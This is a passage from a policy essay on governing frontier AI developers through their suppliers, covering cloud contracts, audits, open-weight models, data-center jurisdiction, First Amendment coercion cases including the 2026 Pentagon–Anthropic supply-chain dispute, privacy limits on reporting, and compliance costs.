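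SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their agreements with 90 days' notice. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that SpaceX could use this clause to demand two or three times the price if computing became scarcer, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Musk replied that the clause works both ways. Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) that the earliest exit is in April 2027, because neither company can give notice before January. If the law also let SpaceX cut off customers it considered unsafe, Anthropic would find it hard to tell a safety decision from a bargaining tactic.

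AI companies have already refused customers for competitive reasons. In 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*). According to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), the Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud provider had put a start-up behind a major AI partner in the queue for scarce chips.

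### Separation and outside audits

Ramzanali would forbid a company to run both a large cloud business and the AI models that depend on it. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to sell their cloud businesses. An independent Google Cloud would no longer have the conflict of interest that comes from checking Google's own models or supplying Google's rivals. But it would still fear losing Anthropic's $121.3 billion, and might fear it more without Google's advertising income to fall back on.

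The same proposal includes a neutrality rule that would require cloud providers to serve all customers on reasonable terms. This would make it harder for a provider to disguise a commercial refusal as a safety measure. But it would also give cloud providers something like a phone company's duty to serve, so the law would need explicit rules for when a provider must refuse.

Outside auditors could help sooner, without breaking up any company. They could compare a provider's reports with its raw billing data and the counters on its chips, and do the same in data centers that developers own. The regulator should choose the auditors and set their fees, so that Amazon or OpenAI could not replace a strict auditor.

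### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a copy and run it. These open-weight models include DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Suppliers have the least control over such a model after its release, because its users don't need the developer's servers, app or account.

R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s. Those chips would draw about 22 kilowatts, less than 20 average American homes, and amount to about 2 percent of the computing covered by the November export rule. A cloud provider or utility would see nothing unusual, and smaller models run on a laptop.

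A user who has downloaded a model can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. A cloud provider can stop offering the model in its marketplace, and a website can delete the file, but neither can recall copies that people have already downloaded. An app store can remove an app built on the model. The developer cannot add a filter to copies on other people's machines or see what users ask them.

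Any effective control has to come before a model's weights are published. A cloud provider could refuse to host the training of a very large model without a regulator's approval, but it could not easily tell whether the developer planned to publish the weights later. Sending 671 gigabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit connection takes about nine minutes and looks like any other large transfer. A rule that requires testing before publication would therefore have to apply to the developer.

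### Where the data centers are

A government can inspect a data center in its own territory or order its operator to cut off a customer, but it has much less power over one abroad. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counted the cloud regions (groups of linked data centers in one area) where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023.

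Only 30 countries had a cloud region with the AI chips covered in the study. China had 27 such regions, the United States 22, and the rest of the world 52. Only nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands, offered the H100, then the best chip for training. Many other countries had only a much older chip, better suited to running models than to training large ones.

The census shows why few governments could have used local data centers to control frontier training. It is three years old, though, and it counted regions rather than chips and left out Google's own chips and private data centers, so it can't be used to measure how much computing each country has today.

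A government without such data centers has to use other powers. The United States has authority over the largest developers and over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together run about six in ten of the world's AI data centers, according to Ramzanali. The European Union can threaten to keep a developer out of a large market. A small country with neither advantage could do little about a secret training run in Texas. It could still order app stores and internet providers to block a chatbot that broke its laws, but they couldn't block copies of an open-weight model that residents had already downloaded.

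If the US government ordered an American company to hand over a customer's records from its data center in Malaysia, and Malaysian law forbade it, the company would have to break one country's law. Lehdonvirta and colleagues warn that claims of jurisdiction over foreign data centers are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them.

### Combining what suppliers know

A regulator could compare records of where chips went, which sites draw a lot of power, and which training runs developers have declared. A site with 30,000 chips, 40 megawatts of demand and no declared use would deserve a visit, even if neither the chip seller nor the utility had noticed anything wrong.

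Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms only if the signals are independent. In the earlier example of a cloud provider with 10,000 customers, screening flagged about 200 honest customers and fewer than five violators. Suppose a second check, on chip purchases, flags 90 percent of violators and 5 percent of honest customers. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, about 14 customers fail both, and 30 percent of them are violators. But a weather agency that rents thousands of chips may fail both checks for the same innocent reason. If most of the 200 honest customers are in a similar position, the second check clears few of them.

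Cloud records could also make an insurer more effective. The policy could require the developer to let its cloud providers confirm the dates and sizes of its largest training runs. The insurer could then compare these with the models the developer had disclosed, and refuse a claim if the developer had hidden a model. The insurer would need the records from every provider and an auditor's report on any data center the developer owned.

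Landlords and their lenders might make the developer buy such a policy. According to Global Data Center Hub, other companies can finance the data centers Anthropic will use because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. An accident that bankrupted Anthropic would therefore hurt them too. But they would need only enough insurance to protect the rent, which could be far less than the harm to everyone else.

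## What legal limits and wider costs apply when a government presses a company through its suppliers?

A government can pass a law that requires suppliers to refuse certain customers, or its officials can pressure suppliers informally. A published law defines the conduct that triggers a refusal, and the developer can challenge it in court. But if an official phones a cloud provider and the provider then drops a developer under its own terms of service, the developer may never find out about the call. It remains unclear how many bank account closures during Operation Choke Point resulted from informal pressure.

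### When urging becomes coercion

The First Amendment limits what the government, but not a private company, may do about speech. Amazon can drop a customer for opinions it dislikes, and an official can publicly ask it to, but the official may not threaten Amazon to make it silence the customer. Courts therefore have to distinguish attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce", as the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains.

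The principle comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. In the notices, the commission thanked the distributor for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. The distributor stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The commission argued that it was only giving advice, since it had no power to ban books. The Supreme Court sided with the publishers because people do not lightly ignore officials' thinly veiled threats, and because the scheme suppressed books that no court had found obscene.

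*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) applied the rule to payment companies. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop handling payments for Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried ads for prostitution along with lawful ones. His letter cited the federal money laundering law. Both companies cut off Backpage within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop, holding that an official's threat can violate the First Amendment even if the official has no power to carry it out. The order did not require the card companies to take Backpage back.

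In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the official did have power over the suppliers, because Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. Howe's *Supreme Court rules for NRA in First Amendment dispute* reports that after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, Vullo urged insurers and banks not to do business with the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA also alleged that she privately offered to overlook other violations at the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups.

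An official who presses a company's suppliers violates the First Amendment if people could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress the company's speech. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's authority over the recipient, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned adverse consequences. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's allegations against Maria Vullo, a former New York financial regulator, met this test if true. But in 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not clearly prohibited her conduct in 2018.

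Vullo's former department will also enforce New York's RAISE Act, so the agency that supervises AI developers will have power over their insurers and banks as well. Applied to an official who wants a cloud provider to drop a developer, the cases suggest the following results:

| What the official does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A senator publicly urges the provider to drop the developer | Lawful persuasion, because one senator cannot penalize the provider |
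| A regulator offers to end an investigation of the provider if it drops a developer that criticized the regulator | Unlawful coercion |
| The regulator makes the same offer because the developer skipped a safety test | A weak free-speech claim, unless the test is a pretext |
| The regulator uses a statute to order a halt to an unapproved training run | Lawful, if the statute is valid and the developer gets a fair hearing |

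A 2023 federal appeals court ruling supports the first row. The court found that Senator Elizabeth Warren did not coerce Amazon when she wrote to criticize its promotion of a book with false claims about Covid. The senators' letter about Grok was probably lawful for the same reason. In the third row, the official punishes the developer's conduct rather than its speech, so the developer would have to rely on other law, such as limits on the agency's powers. Courts have not settled how far training a model or generating its answers counts as speech.

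The hardest part of challenging this pressure in court is often proving that it caused the supplier's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over officials' contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked those contacts to the companies' treatment of their posts. An AI developer would face a similar difficulty if its cloud provider had its own commercial reasons for dropping it.

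### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic, a frontier developer, through its business partners. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon with its model Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, told the department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24 Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

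Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced on X that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Taken literally, this ban covered Anthropic's suppliers as well as its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have Pentagon cloud contracts, so each would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic. The formal designation of March 3 was narrower and excluded Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems, including those that contractors supply. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the wider ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it. The California court noted that the Pentagon could still enforce it by quietly giving future contracts to other companies.

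More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The California court suspended the measures on March 26, so nobody can check that estimate. The three cloud companies kept supplying Anthropic, and its stock filing later in the year listed large contracts with all of them.

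Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A procurement law first enacted in 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a system to deny its function |
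| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was advance notice necessary? | Yes | No, because of the urgency |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |

The government argued that the military cannot depend on software whose maker might restrict it. Pentagon officials first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that Anthropic might alter a later version. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted this concern because the Pentagon needs new versions and Anthropic's training shapes each one. Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to the opinion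 as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic answered that openly negotiating a contract term is not sabotage and that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The government's conduct also undermined its case. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to provide its services on the grounds that they were essential to national security, and the day after the designation a senior official wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California decision, concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

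Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. The technology trade group CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority turned a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

The Pentagon is free to stop buying Claude, as Judge Lin acknowledged, and it has reason to worry about later versions of software that soldiers depend on. That worry does not justify banning a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government did not try to defend that part of the order. The government used business partners against Anthropic, which had refused to remove restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety. If a law meant to enforce safety through suppliers vaguely banned supplying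 "unsafe" developers, officials could use it in the same way.

The designation under the 2018 law is still in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

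### What a supplier may report about its customers

Laws that require suppliers to report on developers must comply with privacy law. The Fourth Amendment usually requires a warrant to search someone's private papers, but it gives much less protection to records that the person has shared with a business. The Supreme Court applied this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, to bank records in 1976 and to dialed telephone numbers in 1979.

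*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) narrowed the doctrine. Without a warrant, robbery investigators had obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days from a suspect's phone company. The Court held, 5–4, that they generally needed a warrant because the records showed the suspect's movements in detail and people who carry a phone cannot realistically avoid creating such records. The Court left the two earlier decisions in place.

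Records of rented chips are closer to bank records than to a phone's location history, because a log of 20,000 chips working for 90 days reveals a company's business rather than somebody's private life. The case for protecting logs of what people ask a chatbot would be much stronger, since they can include questions about illness, sex or crime. Household electricity readings also have some protection. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city utility conducted a search by recording homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, though it considered the search reasonable. A data center's readings don't reveal what people do at home.

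Suppliers have their own rights against government demands for data. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and similar companies hand over data on their hosts every month. But in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules against banks' objections. A standing duty to report can therefore be lawful, especially if it covers a limited set of transactions.

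The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from volunteering customer records to the government. This probably covers most cloud providers. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times. Most other records require a court order based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation, and investigators normally get a warrant for the contents of files and messages.

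A routine report on computing does not fit this scheme, because there is usually no criminal investigation when the provider files it. Congress would do best to write an explicit exception. A state can't override the federal act. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to give records to the attorney general on request, but the attorney general might still have needed a subpoena or court order.

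The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. It mostly does not cover a corporate customer's chip count, but it does cover details of the customer's owners, employees and users. EU or national law can require a provider to report such details if the requirement is proportionate. An American reporting law does not by itself make that disclosure lawful under the GDPR, so a provider could face conflicting duties over data it holds in Europe. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data where that access would conflict with European law.

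| Information from a cloud provider | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, owners and payment details | Congress could probably require it | EU or national law could require it, within limits |
| Number of chips, hours and estimated FLOP | Congress could probably require it | Mostly not personal data, but may be a trade secret |
| Users' conversations with a model | Usually needs a warrant | Bulk collection would probably be unlawful |
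| Code, training data and weights | Usually needs a warrant | Strong protection for personal data and trade secrets |

A lawful report could therefore identify who rented enough chips for a frontier training run. A regulator that wants to examine the code or the safety tests would do better to get them from the developer under a separate law.

### A hearing before the cutoff

A developer that loses access to computing could be ruined before a court hears its case. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit considered the Pentagon's decision to label Hesai, which makes laser sensors, a "Chinese military company". It held that before applying the label, the government must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and let the company answer in writing, unless there is a specific need for urgency. A law on AI suppliers could require the same steps.

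Advance notice would also give a dishonest developer time to copy its model to another provider. A regulator could avoid this by freezing only the disputed training run and then holding a hearing within days, while customers kept using the developer's existing models. A developer that won at the hearing would lose a few days of training. This would largely meet the objection when the government orders the cutoff. But constitutional due process does not bind a private company that drops a customer on its own initiative, so the law would have to give the developer a right to an explanation and an appeal in those cases too.

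Such rights offer little protection if courts don't enforce them. The statute in the California case required a written finding that milder measures were not available and an explanation to Congress, but Judge Lin found only boilerplate. In Washington, the majority held that even if the Pentagon should have given earlier notice, the failure was harmless because the Pentagon had since refused Anthropic's request to reconsider. A small developer might run out of money before it got that far.

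### Private companies making public decisions

If Amazon decides that a developer is too dangerous to serve, voters can't replace Amazon's managers, and the company need not publish its evidence. The obvious safeguard is to have providers check only whether a regulator has given approval based on published criteria. This would solve both problems for conditions set by law, but providers could still refuse customers under their own terms.

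A safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it follows set rules, could also help. The 1961 gambling law protects a phone company that cuts off a line after a police notice. For AI, the safe harbor should also protect a provider that keeps serving a customer after making the required checks, because otherwise refusing service would always be the safer choice. The developer would still need a remedy against the government for a mistaken order.

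Rules could also require officials to put their requests to suppliers in writing and publish them after a delay. This would make informal pressure easier to prove, but an official determined to hide a request could still make it by phone.

### Smaller suppliers and foreign customers

Customer checks have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget. Government auditors who studied 11 banks found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules cost about 2 percent of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1 percent at the three largest. If checks on cloud customers cost a provider $3 million a year, they would take 6 percent of revenue at a provider with $50 million in sales and 0.003 percent at one with $100 billion.

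Applying the duty only to customers renting at least 5,000 advanced chips would remove most of this burden, because most small providers would have nobody to check. At $2 per chip per hour, one such customer would bring in about $88 million a year, so the $3 million would be at most 3.4 percent of the provider's revenue. Small providers with such customers should not be exempt, because a developer trying to avoid detection would look for exempt providers. The threshold would still leave start-ups at a disadvantage to Google, which owns its data centers, unless the same reporting duty applied to developers that own their chips.

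Foreign customers may leave American suppliers if they fear that the US government will read their records or cut them off. After Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programs in 2013, the think tank ITIF predicted that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. Amazon's cloud revenue still grew from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016, though it might have grown faster without the revelations.

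The International Criminal Court is a clearer case of a customer leaving. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product. Most customers have less reason to fear sanctions, but the June 2026 order to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 affected ordinary companies that had done nothing wrong.

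A high threshold would keep most foreign customers out of any reports. Agreements with allied governments could apply the same rules to customers in those countries, who would then gain less by switching suppliers. Neither safeguard would protect foreign customers from a sudden order under emergency or export powers. To protect them, Congress would have to limit those powers, for example by requiring a judge's approval before the government cuts off a customer in an allied country.
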